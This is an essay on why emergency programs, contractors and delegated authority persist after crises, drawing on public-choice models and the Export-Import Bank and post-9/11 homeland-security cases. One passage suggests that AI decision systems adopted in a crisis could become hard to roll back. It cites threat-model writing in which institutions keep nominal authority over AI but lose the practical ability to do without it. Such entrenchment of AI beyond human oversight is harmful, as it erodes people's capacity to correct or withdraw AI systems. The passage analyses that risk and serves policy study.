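# Contractors, agencies and beneficiaries that lobby to keep emergency programs, and whether AI providers would do the same

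## Emergency programs and the groups that come to depend on them

Some emergency programs are still running decades after the emergency has passed. One is the Export-Import Bank of the United States, which finances and insures sales of American goods abroad. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in February 1934 through *Executive Order 6581*, with $11 million of capital, citing a national emergency of widespread unemployment and disorganized industry. Congress chartered the Bank in 1945, and in fiscal year 2025 the Bank approved $8.7 billion of transactions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank* (2026).

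The Export-Import Bank's present charter expires on December 31, 2026. As of December 1, Congress had not decided whether to renew the Bank or close it (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline*). The Bank's supporters had been campaigning for months. In March the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), in *Support for the Export-Import Bank*, asked for a ten-year renewal, citing a default rate of 0.266 percent from fiscal 2016. By the end of fiscal 2025 the rate was 1.023 percent, the Congressional Research Service reports, and the Bank has to stop new financing if it reaches 2 percent, a limit the Chamber also wants Congress to raise. None of this makes the Bank a waste of money, since a program can outlive its crisis because it turned out to be worth keeping. Supporters argue that the Bank fills gaps left by private lenders and matches the credit that other governments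 offer their exporters, while critics call it corporate welfare.

An emergency program is any spending, contract, agency or legal power that a government creates or greatly enlarges in response to a crisis. Its constituency is the people and organizations that gain from it and would lose if it ended. The Bank's constituency includes exporters and their suppliers, the lenders whose loans it guarantees, and its own staff. Many constituencies include contractors, which are firms that a government pays to supply goods, software or services.

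Delegated authority is the power to make or carry out a decision after those who held that power have handed it to an agency, a firm or an AI system. Congress has delegated authority to the Bank's board to choose which export deals deserve public backing, and the Bank's staff can approve deals below $25 million (up from $10 million) without a board vote. Rollback means ending an emergency program or returning delegated authority to whoever held it before.

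### Higgs's ratchet

The best-known account of why crisis measures stay is the ratchet effect, in which government grows in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back. *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs 2009) condenses the argument, which the economist Robert Higgs first made at length in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. His argument belongs to public choice, the study of politics that assumes voters, officials and firms pursue their own interests, as in markets, though he gives ideology a larger part than is usual in that field. He divides each episode into five phases.

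Before a crisis, almost every large proposal has organized opponents as well as organized supporters, and the opponents usually block or weaken it. Higgs compares this to a logjam. Groups that cannot win in normal years can still prepare by drafting the measures they want and getting opinion leaders used to them.

When a crisis breaks, a frightened public demands that officials do something, mostly without a view on what, and government begins to expand. A few of the plans that officials take up are new, but agencies or lobbies already wanted the rest, so a program can have a constituency before it exists. In Higgs's example, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 was mostly a collection of provisions that the Department of Justice had long sought. Lobbies supplied the subsidy schemes that went into the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933. Such measures can now pass partly because groups stop obstructing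 one another, each dropping its objections to the others' favorite measures in return for its own.

In the maturity phase, the crisis continues and the new arrangements become routine. Those who won programs try to enlarge their budgets and defend them against critics, many of whom are rivals elsewhere in government. The public adapts too. Higgs recalls that young men in the 1950s thought about the military draft much as they thought about the chance that a drunk driver might hit them. Political scientists call the general process policy feedback. A policy changes who is organized and what they want, and so changes later politics.

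Retrenchment starts when the danger fades and people tire of the burdens. Now the winners have something to lose. Higgs describes them as "iron triangles", each consisting of the legislative committees that oversee and fund a program, the bureau that runs it and the private parties who profit from it. People fight harder to keep a benefit than to gain the same benefit in the first place, and legislators dislike imposing a heavy loss on a few constituents for the sake of a small gain to everyone else. (Why a few large gainers so often prevail over many small losers is a theory in its own right.)

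One tactic in this phase is to redefine the danger. After 1945 the American armed forces faced a cut from a wartime peak above 40 percent of GDP to about 1 percent, their share in 1940, and their leaders argued that the Soviet threat required a much larger force. Higgs calls that threat "alleged", which is contestable, and concedes in a note that the Soviets did endanger many Europeans and Asians. Another tactic is to keep the agency and change its mission. The War Finance Corporation steered capital to priority industries during the First World War, and after the armistice its managing director turned it to financing exports to Europe. The Export-Import Bank's mission has changed too. In February 2026 its board approved a loan of up to $10 billion, the largest in its history, to build a reserve of critical minerals inside the United States and reduce dependence on China.

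After a crisis, some emergency agencies continue under new names, some emergency laws stay in force, and courts keep citing decisions that judges made under pressure. People who believe the government handled the crisis well are more willing to let it act the next time.

What counts as insufficient retrenchment depends on the comparison. Higgs does not compare government after the crisis with government before it, since a growing government would be larger anyway. The yardstick is the level government would have reached had it kept growing at its pre-crisis rate. Let *G* be the logarithm of government's "true size", a composite of its size, scope and power. On a logarithmic scale steady growth at rate *g* is a straight line, so for a crisis that starts at time 0 and has fully wound down by time *T*, retrenchment is insufficient if

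*G*(*T*) > *G*(0) + *gT*.

Suppose a government of size 100 is growing by 2 percent a year when a ten-year crisis begins. Without the crisis, it would have reached about 122 by the end of that period. If it grows to 180 and then falls back to 140, the ratchet is 18. If it falls back to 122, there is no ratchet, although the government is a fifth larger than before the crisis. The ratchet is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the government would have grown without the crisis, and there is no agreed index of its true size.

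Higgs calls the people who drive all this opportunists, and they work both inside and outside government. The insiders are presidents, whose discretion peaks early in a crisis, and officials who have plans already prepared or new agencies to protect. The outsiders are ideologues who have failed to win converts in normal times and firms seeking privileges that yield a rent, which is income above what a firm or person could earn in their next best use. Higgs ranks their possible gains, from least to most potent, as new personnel, new policies, new agencies, new statutes and new court decisions. The response to the 1973 energy crisis moved up this ranking. Richard Nixon created a Federal Energy Office, which became the Federal Energy Administration by statute in 1974 and the Department of Energy in 1977. Closing an agency may not undo the gain. The government eliminated the Agricultural Adjustment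 Administration, but the Department of Agriculture took over its functions and has supported farm prices and incomes since the 1930s.

The word "opportunist" implies bad faith, which the argument does not require. Officials who sincerely believe in a program will defend it just as hard, and Higgs grants that some managers of emergency programs are keen to return to normal.

Higgs's whole account assumes a public that looks to government as the "savior of first resort" in a national emergency. A public that expected charities, churches or markets to cope would give officials and lobbyists no such opening. Higgs traces this outlook in the United States and Western Europe to the rise of progressivism about a century ago. The assumption is hard to test because nearly every rich democracy with usable data has met it for most of the period. The evidence is also selective. The 2009 paper is a policy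 primer by a critic of big government, and its cases are mostly ones in which something survived. It does not estimate a termination hazard, the chance that a program existing at the start of a year ends during that year, so readers cannot tell whether survival is the rule.

### The Swedish objection

Tyler Cowen's *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?* (2021) points to Sweden as a counterexample to the idea that crises explain the growth of government. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a relatively mild depression in the 1930s, yet it built one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Cowen's explanation relies on technology, because communications and methods of organization made very large institutions possible only in the late nineteenth century. Robert Higgs's *Government Growth* provides figures for checking the Swedish case.

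| Government spending, percent of GDP | Sweden | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 7.5 |
| 1920 | 10.9 | 26.2 | 12.1 |
| 1937 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 19.7 |
| 1960 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 27.0 |
| 1980 | 60.1 | 43.0 | 31.4 |
| 1996 | 64.1 | 43.0 | 32.4 |

Britain's share doubled across the First World War and did not come back down, as the ratchet would predict. Sweden's hardly moved over the same period, and more than half of its rise came in peacetime, between 1960 and 1980.

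Bryan Caplan, an economist writing on Econlib (2014), had found the Swedish case devastating until a look at the wartime budgets. During the Second World War government's share of national output jumped by 25 percentage points in Sweden, against 35 in the United States, so Sweden had much of the crisis without the fighting. Cowen replied in the comments that the spike had not moved Sweden off its long-run trend, which is the very test that Higgs's definition sets. Caplan answered that the trend bends in the 1930s and that some of the wartime growth stayed. The quarrel turns on where one draws the pre-crisis line, and a chart cannot settle that. (Higgs turned up in the same thread to complain that the discussion had little to do with what the book claimed.)

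Statistical work gives Cowen some support. Durevall and Henrekson, two Swedish economists, found signs that spending in Britain adjusts unevenly, particularly after the Second World War, but concluded that the ratchet does not generally explain the growth of government spending. Defenders of the theory can accept this conclusion because, as Hall and Yonk (2025) stress in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs's framework leaves room for other causes of growth.

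The objection concerns the total size of government, not whether a given program outlasts its crisis. A state can keep every emergency agency and still return to its old spending trend if it spends less on something else. It can also grow much larger after closing all of them. The Export-Import Bank barely registers in a spending total because it charges fees. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bank sent the Treasury a net $9.8 billion between fiscal 1992 and 2025. The bank's list of customers would explain more about why it still exists than a national budget like Sweden's would.

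### Spending, supplier and authority

A proposal to roll back an emergency program may target its spending, its supplier, or the authority behind it. Each can be changed without the others, and each has different defenders.

Spending is the easiest to measure and to restore. *Farm Commodity Programs* (Canada, 2005) explains that Congress set up direct payments to American wool producers in 1954 on the ground that wool was an essential and strategic commodity. That was a defense rationale, though no particular emergency lay behind it. The payments ended after 1995, but Congress brought support back, and a Department of Agriculture notice (USDA, 2025) sets a 2026 loan rate of $1.60 a pound for graded wool, higher than before.

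A government can replace a supplier without changing the program or its legal basis. If a health ministry moves its records from one software company to another, patients may never notice, but the first company loses everything it gained from the arrangement. Switching costs, which are the money, time and disruption needed to replace a supplier or system, help protect that company. Lock-in occurs when these costs keep a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. The officials who run the program may resent the supplier but still argue against replacing it, because they would have to deal with the disruption.

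Government authority can last or grow with little spending, so budget figures alone can miss it. New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War, as Higgs points out, and rent control costs the treasury little. The Social Security Act of 1935 immediately expanded the government's power and scope, but the program took two decades to have a major effect on federal spending.

Conversely, an agency can lose its authority but keep nearly everything else. Its opponents then have to win again later, because its constituency is still in place. *Energy Considerations for EXIM Reauthorization*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that Congress let the Export-Import Bank's authorization lapse for five months in 2015, which overlapped with a shortage of board members that lasted almost four years. The Bank could not approve large or long-term deals, but its existing loans, staff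 and customers remained. In 2019 Congress renewed the charter for seven years and provided for a temporary board so that vacancies could not stop the Bank for so long again.

Decisions that a government has handed to software raise the same problem. When the pandemic cancelled school exams in 2020, the British government let an algorithm set students' grades, then went back to teachers' assessments after a public outcry (*The Digital Gorilla*, 2026). Michigan had a much worse experience with MiDAS, a system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud that falsely accused tens of thousands of people. One administrative decision switched it on, but *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) reports that dismantling even part of it took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

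Dedyaev attributes the difficulty to what officials can count. They can cite money saved and violations detected in a budget request, whereas the harm from a false accusation falls on the accused. Unlike the Michigan claimants, the British students also had teachers who could do the grading instead and a results day on which everyone learned the bad news together. Without an alternative like those teachers, the legal right to take a decision back may be worth little. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes that point about institutions that keep formal authority over AI but have no workable way of managing without it.

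Suppose that in a future crisis a benefits office, a hospital system or an army lets AI systems make decisions that people used to make, because it has too few people to make them all. When the crisis ends, someone proposes giving those decisions back to people. The AI provider, a company that develops AI models or sells systems built on them, would lose income. The agency may have let go the staff who once did the work, and part of the public may prefer the quicker answers. Any of these groups might object, but it is unclear which would or whether they would succeed. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes a related argument on a larger scale, that dependence on AI and public support for it could make restraint politically hard, though job losses and misuse could turn opinion the other way.

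## Why a few large gainers can outlast many small losers

Many emergency programs cost each taxpayer very little and bring a few firms a great deal. Taxpayers have nearly all the votes, so it is not obvious why the firms can keep these programs going after the emergency ends. Economists have offered several explanations, which do not all apply to the same programs.

### Ten firms and 100 million taxpayers

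Suppose an emergency program gives ten firms $50 million a year each, and 100 million taxpayers pay $5 a year each for it. Gains and losses both total $500 million. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even when all of them are rational and agree on what they want. Many social scientists had assumed that they would, which would make the firms and the taxpayers evenly matched.

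If the program ended, taxpayers who had done nothing would save their $5 along with everyone else. Suppose that $5 million of lobbying, by either side, shifts the program's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. A taxpayer who gives $5 to the campaign against it changes that chance by one in five million, for an expected return of a ten-thousandth of a cent. A firm that pays for a whole $5 million campaign can expect a return of $10 million a year. It is therefore rational for the firm to lobby and for the taxpayer not to. Economists call it free riding when people leave the cost of a shared benefit to others.

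The ten firms also free ride, but less. Each counts only its own $50 million gain, not the other $450 million, so it stops adding to the campaign when another $1 million would raise the odds of success by less than 2 percentage points. The ten together would benefit from spending more until another $1 million raised the odds by only 0.2 points. Olson concludes that small groups may act voluntarily but usually do less than would be best for their members. The biggest member also tends to pay more than its share. If one firm gained $300 million and the other nine shared $200 million, the big firm might pay for the whole campaign, which Olson calls the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

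Large groups can organize if they can compel people to pay, or if they offer members something that outsiders cannot have. A farm cooperative that markets its members' crops can also lobby for them, but an association that only lobbied for lower taxes would struggle to collect dues. Olson thought the membership and power of big lobbies were mostly a by-product of these other activities.

This explains who wins, but not why a crisis would matter. The ten firms were just as few and as well placed before the emergency, so they should have been able to get the program without one.

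### How a program raises its own stakes

Anyone who blames a lobby for a program's survival has to say what the program itself changed. If farmers can organize to keep a subsidy, they could presumably have organized to obtain it, so the earlier decision to introduce it doesn't explain why it survives. Coate and Morris (1995) address this objection in *Policy Persistence*, a working paper that became an *American Economic Review* article in 1999. They argue that people invest in order to profit from a policy, and the investment raises what they would pay to keep it.

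Suppose a firm could earn 100 a year from a program and 90 from its ordinary customers. It would then spend at most 10 to get the program. Opponents would spend 25 to prevent it, so in normal times the program is not adopted. In a crisis, the opponents stand aside and the program begins. The firm converts its plant and retrains its staff, after which it could earn only 60 from ordinary customers. The program still pays 100, so the firm would now spend up to 40 to keep it. When the crisis ends, the opponents are again willing to spend 25, but they lose, although the program is worth no more to the public than before.

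In the formal model, a firm chooses between an ordinary sector, where it earns *a*, and a sector that the policy favors, where it earns *b*. Moving in either direction costs *s*. A firm still in the ordinary sector has a stake of

*b* − *s* − *a*,

while a firm that has already moved has a stake of

*b* − (*a* − *s*) = *b* + *s* − *a*.

The firm's stake rises by 2*s* because it has already paid to move in and would have to pay again to move out. With *b* = 115, *a* = 90 and *s* = 15, the stake rises from 10 to 40, as in the simpler example.

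In Coate and Morris's model, the firm must win over a politician rather than defeat organized opponents. The politician cares about the country's total wealth but will give up some of it for private gain, so the firm must offer a contribution. Suppose the policy costs citizens 60, and the politician will give up two units of national wealth for one unit of personal income. If the firm is still outside, it must pay 15 to move in, and the policy takes national wealth from 90 to 40 (115 − 15 − 60). The politician's price for that loss of 50 is 25, but the firm will offer no more than 10. If the firm is already inside, keeping the policy leaves wealth at 55, and ending it leaves 75, because the firm must pay 15 to move back. The loss is now only 20, so the price is 10, and the firm would pay up to 40. Moving in therefore raises the firm's offer and lowers the politician's price. Even an honest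 politician has more reason to hesitate, since ending the policy now means paying for a second move.

In Coate and Morris's model, past policy has no effect on current policy if firms can move at no cost, and the more money firms have sunk into a program, the longer it should last. This prediction is easier to check than Higgs's observation that people fight harder to keep a benefit than to gain one. Coate and Morris find explanations like his plausible in some cases but hard to use, because it is difficult to know what people regard as theirs by right. They also mention that a program can show its beneficiaries who the other beneficiaries are, which makes it easier for them to organize. This happened with homeland security contractors after 2001.

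One weakness of the result is that it assumes only the firm can lobby, and Coate and Morris admit that their theory "critically depends" on this. If citizens were organized, they would pay up to 60 to end the policy, outbidding the firm's 40. The result therefore requires the free riding Olson described among the losers, but little of it among the winners. If ten firms each have a stake of 4 in a policy that costs 10 to secure, no firm will pay the full amount alone, and the policy may end because none contributes. It may also survive if each firm expects the others to put in 1. A trade association could help by coordinating their contributions.

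Officials who foresee this may refuse a measure that would do good. Suppose an emergency makes the policy worth 100 to citizens in the first period and nothing afterwards. After costs, citizens gain 40 if it stops on time but lose 20 overall if it runs for a second period. A leader who cannot bind a successor may reject it, even when a strictly temporary version would leave everyone better off, including the firm.

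The mechanism also works in reverse. Coate and Morris apply it to lenders such as the World Bank, which attach policy conditions to their loans. If a government suspends a subsidy for the length of a loan, firms may have moved out of the subsidized activity by the end and will no longer pay to bring the subsidy back. On this reasoning, a long enough pause can end an emergency program for good. But Congress renewed the Export-Import Bank's charter even after the long board shortage, so a long pause can't be relied on to end a program.

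### Tullock's transitional gains trap

The converted firm still makes a profit, but Gordon Tullock, one of the founders of public choice, described programs that no longer enrich anybody and are still hard to end. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* traces the idea to a short 1975 article, "The Transitional Gains Trap".

Taxi licenses are a common example. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, and each license brings in $10,000 a year more than the driver and car could earn elsewhere. If safe investments pay 5 percent, a buyer will pay $200,000 for the license, since $10,000 is 5 percent of that. The original holder, who got the license free from the city, keeps the $200,000, and the buyer earns only an ordinary return. If the city then lifts the limit, the buyer loses $200,000 and the original holder loses nothing. According to the FTC, the American competition regulator, many economists see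 taxi regulation as a windfall for the first generation of owners. The economist John Kay thinks the harm from restrictive licensing is usually irreversible.

The loss depends on what buyers expected. If they saw a 5 percent chance each year that the city would abolish the limit, they would pay only about $100,000, because

$10,000 / (0.05 + 0.05) = $100,000.

While the limit lasts they earn 10 percent, which pays them for the risk. They will still fight abolition, but they have half as much to lose and a weaker claim to compensation. A government can therefore weaken a program's future defenders by convincing people early on that the program will end.

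A benefit can favor early recipients even when it doesn't come with a license they can sell. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, gives the example of Alaska, which considered giving its oil revenue to residents in cash. Because any American may move to Alaska, newcomers would have kept arriving until payments and local wages fell so far that life there was no better than in Seattle. The big gains would have gone to the people who were there first.

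Tullock's other example is state universities. The first graduates in South Carolina were rare and did well out of their degrees. More students came until a degree paid no better than going straight to work. By then the university cost the state money and, in Tullock's view, gave students no net benefit, yet the students enrolled at any moment would have lost if it had closed. The example assumes that a university benefits only its graduates, which few people would accept, but it shows how the gains from a program can come at the start while the potential losses from ending it remain.

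A city could escape the trap by buying back the licenses, since passengers usually gain more from open entry than owners lose. But Tullock thought open cash payments to a well-organized group were too blatant to pass in a democracy. The trap is not always permanent, though. Tullock points out that England deliberately dismantled a highly developed system of privileges in the nineteenth century, but he admits he does not know how the reformers built political support.

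### Voters who cannot tell whether they would win

None of the explanations so far would work if voters just counted gainers and losers. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows that a majority can vote against its own interest, even without lobbying, if people do not know beforehand whether they will gain or lose.

Their example is opening a country to foreign trade, but the arithmetic is the same for closing an emergency program. Suppose there are 100 voters. Closing the program would bring $200 each to 40 of them, who know it. Of the other 60, 20 would also gain $200 and 40 would lose $200, but nobody can tell which. Each of the 60 therefore expects to lose

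(40 × $200 − 20 × $200) / 60 ≈ $67.

The proposal fails by 60 votes to 40, although it would have left 60 people better off and 40 worse off. Timidity or confusion doesn't explain the no votes, because the voters know exactly how many people would win and care only about their average result.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a proposal that hurts most of them. If ten voters are sure to gain $300, and the other 90 know that 20 of them will gain $300 and 70 will lose $67, but not who, everyone expects to come out ahead and the proposal passes unanimously. Once the 70 find out that they lose, they can repeal it. But when voters reject a proposal, they don't find out who would have gained, so they keep rejecting it however often it comes up. This difference favors the status quo.

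A crisis can let a government adopt a measure that voters would have rejected. Fernandez and Rodrik cite the trade reforms of Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed them against the wishes of business, which later became their staunchest defender. An emergency program that turns out to help most people could win supporters in the same way. One that turns out to hurt most people should not last, because voters have seen its results and know what repeal would restore. That second prediction probably becomes less reliable with time. Two years after a crisis, people remember how they lived without the program, but after thirty years they would again be unsure what the change would bring.

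Ciccone (1998), in *Resistance to reform*, replies that uncertainty can make a reform more likely both to pass and to last. Once the reform is in force, people move into the activities it favors and then vote to keep it, even if they would have opposed it had they known the outcome. Coate and Morris make a similar argument about firms. Fernandez and Rodrik also assume that strong preferences count for no more than weak ones. If people could lobby without cost, the side with the larger total gain would win and the bias would vanish. The winners could also promise to compensate the losers, but after the vote a majority might have good reason to break the promise.

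### Becker's reply and the power of numbers

Small groups do not always beat large ones, and the economist Gary Becker gave one reason why. Transfers usually cost the payers more than the recipients gain, because taxes and subsidies change how people behave. Economists call the difference deadweight cost. Suppose the ten firms still receive $500 million, but the program is so wasteful that each taxpayer loses $15 instead of $5. Taxpayers then have three times as much reason to oppose it, and the firms have no more reason to defend it. In Becker's account, waste strengthens a program's opponents, so among programs with equally strong supporters, the more wasteful ones should end first.

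Becker and Mulligan (2003), in *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, tested a related idea, that taxpayers resist taxes less when the taxes do less damage. Across many countries from 1973 to 1990, those with broad and fairly flat taxes had larger governments. Large governments might need efficient taxes, so Becker and Mulligan also studied episodes such as wars and oil shocks, when spending changed for outside reasons, and concluded that spending did not drive the tax structure. The evidence supports Becker on the overall size of government but does not show that wasteful programs close.

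Olson's arithmetic is a serious problem for Becker's argument that opposition from losers restrains wasteful programs. A taxpayer who loses $15 and gives $5 to the opposing campaign can expect 0.0003 cents in return. Becker's restraint requires losers who are already organized, such as a rival industry or another agency after the same money. Tullock adds that some waste is deliberate, because complicated procedures hide a transfer that voters would reject if they saw it plainly.

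*Inefficient Redistribution* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) offers another reason waste might help a program. Farmers could ask for either high crop prices or cash payments to everyone now farming. Cash would cost the country less, but high prices also keep farmers in farming and attract newcomers, and a larger group has more power to demand help next time. The argument holds only if governments cannot bind their successors and a group's power grows with its numbers, at least up to a point.

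The second condition seems to contradict Olson. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that Olson showed only that small groups find it easier to organize, not that they are stronger once everyone has organized. They point to the National Rifle Association, whose membership rose from one million in 1977 to 2.6 million in 1983, as it was gaining national influence. In Colombia in the 1920s, political entrepreneurs organized coffee growers, most of them smallholders. The American farm lobby, by contrast, lost ground in Congress from the 1960s to the 1980s as people left the land. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that influence may attract members rather than the other way round.

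Large groups can lobby without the backing of their industry. OpenStax's *Special Interest Politics* recounts that the United Steelworkers union lobbied fiercely for an American tariff on Chinese tires after the industry had lost 5,000 jobs in five years. American tire companies did not favor the tariff, because most of them imported tires. A union is the kind of large group that Olson expected to succeed, since it can often require workers to pay dues.

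### Lobbying where agencies hold the authority

The models so far concern laws and payments. When a legislature has delegated authority to an agency, a constituency can also lobby the agency, and the legislature can anticipate this. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) includes both possibilities in one model with a Congress, an agency and an industry.

The industry wants no regulation, which counts as 0, and the agency wants some higher level *x*. After the agency proposes a rule, the industry can push the final policy down with analyses, testimony or threats to sue. The industry's cost is α times the square of the distance it pushes, and each unit of pushing imposes a cost of β on the agency. The agency allows for this when it drafts the rule, and the outcome is

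*x* − β/(2α).

Suppose the agency wants 10 and α is 1. If β is 8, the outcome is 6, and the industry lobbies to get it. If β is 20, the outcome is 0, and the industry spends nothing because the agency gives way in advance. Groll and O'Halloran suggest defining capture as this second case. That is a problem for anyone studying emergency programs, because the most influential constituency may leave no record of lobbying.

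Congress does better with an agency somewhat tougher than itself, because that offsets the pressure. It limits how far the agency may depart from a baseline rule, and allows more room when events are harder to predict. Suppose Congress cares only about policy and wants 8, the agency wants 10, and β is 8. If unexpected shocks can move results by up to 5 in either direction, Congress allows the agency a margin of 3. If a crisis raises the maximum shock to 20, the margin becomes 18. In the model, the margin should shrink back to 3 when calm returns. But Groll and O'Halloran report, citing Craig Volden's work on American states, that legislatures rarely take back discretion once they have delegated it.

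Their model cannot explain this, because it has only one round. One possible reason, from Coate and Morris, is that firms will have built a business around the agency's decisions. The agency has motives too, which the economist William Niskanen modeled as the pursuit of a larger budget. Groll and O'Halloran add that agencies short of expertise may in effect pass their rule-making on to the industries they regulate. Such an agency would find it hard to hand the power back, since it no longer does the work itself.

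### Which programs should survive

| Explanation | Programs likely to survive | Programs likely to end |
|---|---|---|
| Olson | Large payments to a few firms, at a small cost to each loser | Thin benefits for many people, or costs that fall on an organized rival |
| Coate and Morris | Programs that made firms invest in special plant, systems or staff | Purchases of standard goods from firms with other customers |
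| Tullock | Benefits that people had to pay for, such as traded licenses | Benefits whose holders paid nothing to get them |
| Fernandez and Rodrik | Programs whose removal would affect most people unpredictably | Programs that most people know have hurt them |
| Becker | Programs that deliver their benefits cheaply | Wasteful programs with organized opponents |
| Acemoglu and Robinson | Aid that keeps many people in the favored occupation | One-off payments to a fixed list of people |
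| Groll and O'Halloran | Powers over an industry that can make resistance costly for the agency | Powers that Congress finds it easy to exercise itself |

The predictions conflict most over investment. Coate and Morris expect programs to last longest where firms would find it costly to move elsewhere. Acemoglu and Robinson expect the most wasteful help where people can leave easily, because a group has to work harder to keep them. They observe that textiles and other consumer goods often get more protection than industries with more specialized workers and equipment. Both predictions could be right, because the first is about how long aid lasts and the second is about what form it takes. But the textile evidence counts against a simple rule that the most specialized industries win the most help.

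If a government buys masks from ten clothing makers during an epidemic and hires one software firm to build a case-tracking system, Olson would expect lobbying for both contracts. Coate and Morris would expect the clothing makers to go back to making shirts and the software firm to lobby to keep its contract, even if the mask contracts were worth more. Their explanation and Tullock's also imply that the chance of a surviving program ending in a given year should be highest in its first years, before firms have adapted their businesses to it and buyers have paid for their places in it. If programs ended at the same rate at every age, that would be evidence against both explanations.

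## How contractors organized around homeland security after 9/11

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The department absorbed existing agencies such as the Coast Guard and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and became a large new customer for equipment, software and consultants. Some of its suppliers had lobbied in Washington for decades, while others were new to lobbying. American law requires lobbyists to register and name the issues they work on, so researchers can see who began lobbying after the attacks and who continued.

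### Where the money went

Official figures for the Department of Homeland Security start in fiscal 2004, because its agencies had previously belonged to other parts of government. Ellman and Sanders (2014), in *U.S. Department of Homeland Security Contract and Grant Spending*, a report for CSIS, took them from the government's public database of contracts and adjusted them to 2013 dollars. The department's contract obligations, the sums it had committed to pay, rose by two-thirds between 2004 and 2005 and by almost another quarter in 2006, roughly doubling in two years. The increase had little to do with terrorism, because most of it came from FEMA's response to Hurricanes Ivan and Katrina, while spending by most other parts of the department stayed fairly stable.

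The department's contract obligations later shrank, by an average of 6.3 percent a year from 2009 to 2012. Between 2011 and 2012 they fell 15 percent, from $14.8 billion to $12.7 billion, while the Pentagon's contracts fell 6 percent. Six big defense companies, among them Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, lost far more than other suppliers. Their contracts with the department fell from $2.1 billion in 2011 to $0.8 billion in 2013. Coate and Morris would expect companies like these, which also have military customers, to defend homeland security work less fiercely than firms with no other market.

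The cutback did not last either. Sweetspot's *Federal Capture Intelligence*, a commercial tally of federal records, puts the department's contract obligations at $166.9 billion between October 2021 and early September 2026, or about $34 billion a year. Inflation accounts for only a small part of the increase since 2011. These totals exclude the department's grants to states and cities but include disaster relief and immigration enforcement, so they can't measure how much of the response to 9/11 survives.

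No single company dominated the market. Lockheed Martin led Government Executive's *Top 25 Homeland Security Contractors* (2008) with $473 million, or 4 percent of the department's $11.7 billion of purchases. The next four, Northrop Grumman, IBM, L-3 Communications and Unisys, brought the total to 17 percent. Boeing, which was building a network of border sensors called SBInet that the department later cancelled, came seventh. If shares stayed the same, even Lockheed Martin would have received only four cents of each extra dollar the department spent on purchases. On Olson's reasoning, these firms had much more reason to lobby for their own contracts than for a bigger budget.

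### Who came to lobby

In "Lobbying after 9/11" (*Policy Studies Journal*), the political scientist Tim LaPira used lobbying disclosure reports to study how interest groups responded to the new Department of Homeland Security. He counted 1,782 groups that reported lobbying on homeland security through 2008. These could have been groups already in Washington that turned to a fashionable new subject, or new groups that set up there to exploit it.

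To tell these apart, LaPira sorted the groups by when they arrived in Washington. "Long-term" groups registered to lobby before 1998, the year the reports became available online. "Short-term" groups hired a lobbyist or opened a Washington office between 1999 and 2001, so they were still new to Washington when the attacks came. "Simultaneous" groups came to Washington after September 11 specifically to lobby on homeland security.

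Long-established groups, some of which may have been in Washington since the Second World War or earlier, took up homeland security for a while and then went back to their old issues. Groups new to Washington came for homeland security and stayed. LaPira does not make the comparison, but these newcomers resemble Coate and Morris's firm that has paid to move into a favored sector. They had opened their offices only for homeland security, so they had no other Washington work to return to, as the established groups did.

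LaPira concludes that the new policy created the lobbying. This is the "government demand" theory of interest groups, a form of policy feedback in which officials choose what to pay attention to and their activity gives groups a reason to organize. The theory's main evidence predates the attacks. *Drawing Lobbyists to Washington* (2005), which LaPira co-wrote, matched more than 45,000 lobbying registrations from 1996 to 2000 with measures of government activity on each issue. Government attention to an issue explained lobbying on it more consistently than federal spending or the number of businesses in the field did.

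The finding is evidence against the popular story that contractors talked the government into a homeland security program they could profit from, since a company that hired its first lobbyist in 2003 can't have lobbied for a law passed in 2002. But LaPira's summary, "Homeland Security created more lobbying. Not the other way around", is too strong. His simultaneous class contains only groups that arrived after the attacks, so their late arrival follows from the definition. The law that set up the department passed more than a year after the attacks, and companies that registered in between could have tried to influence it. Older lobbies and agencies also had plans ready, as Higgs's account of the USA PATRIOT Act suggests.

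May, Sapotichne and Workman (2009) found less change over the same period in *Widespread Policy Disruption and Interest Mobilization*. They expected confusion over who was in charge to upset the usual balance of interests in eight policy areas that the attacks had disrupted, but found limited evidence that it had. Their findings and LaPira's could both hold if the old groups soon went back to their old issues while the newcomers gathered around the new department. Policy areas that existed before 2001 would then look much the same afterwards.

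For anyone trying to end a program, its current defenders matter more than the people who asked for it. The newcomers LaPira studied were still lobbying years after the attacks, and by then they had contracts to protect. He did not test whether their lobbying kept any particular program going.

### Registering, hiring, giving and spreading the work

*IT Lobbies for Cyber-Security* (Carlson, 2005) reported that the network-security firms SecureInfo, Symantec and SecureLogix registered to lobby Congress for the first time in October 2001, a few weeks after the attacks and before the Department of Homeland Security existed. Many other security companies followed. Lobbying firms sought this business too. Book's *The rise of the homeland security lobbyist* described several Washington firms that had set up homeland security units, including the law firm Venable, whose managing partner spoke of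 new legal and regulatory challenges for manufacturing, transportation and other industries. Some newcomers to lobbying therefore wanted protection from new rules rather than contracts.

Contractors also hired people who had worked in government. Emergent BioSolutions, which sells anthrax vaccine, used former aides to Vice President Dick Cheney as lobbyists. This movement between government and industry is known as the revolving door, and it includes company staff who become government officials. *Political Connections and Government Contracting*, an international study, found that a defense company with former military personnel of the purchasing country in its management wins contracts worth around 40 percent more. The effect is stronger for high-ranking officers. Former officers might know what an army needs as well as have friends inside it, so the figure may reflect more than favoritism.

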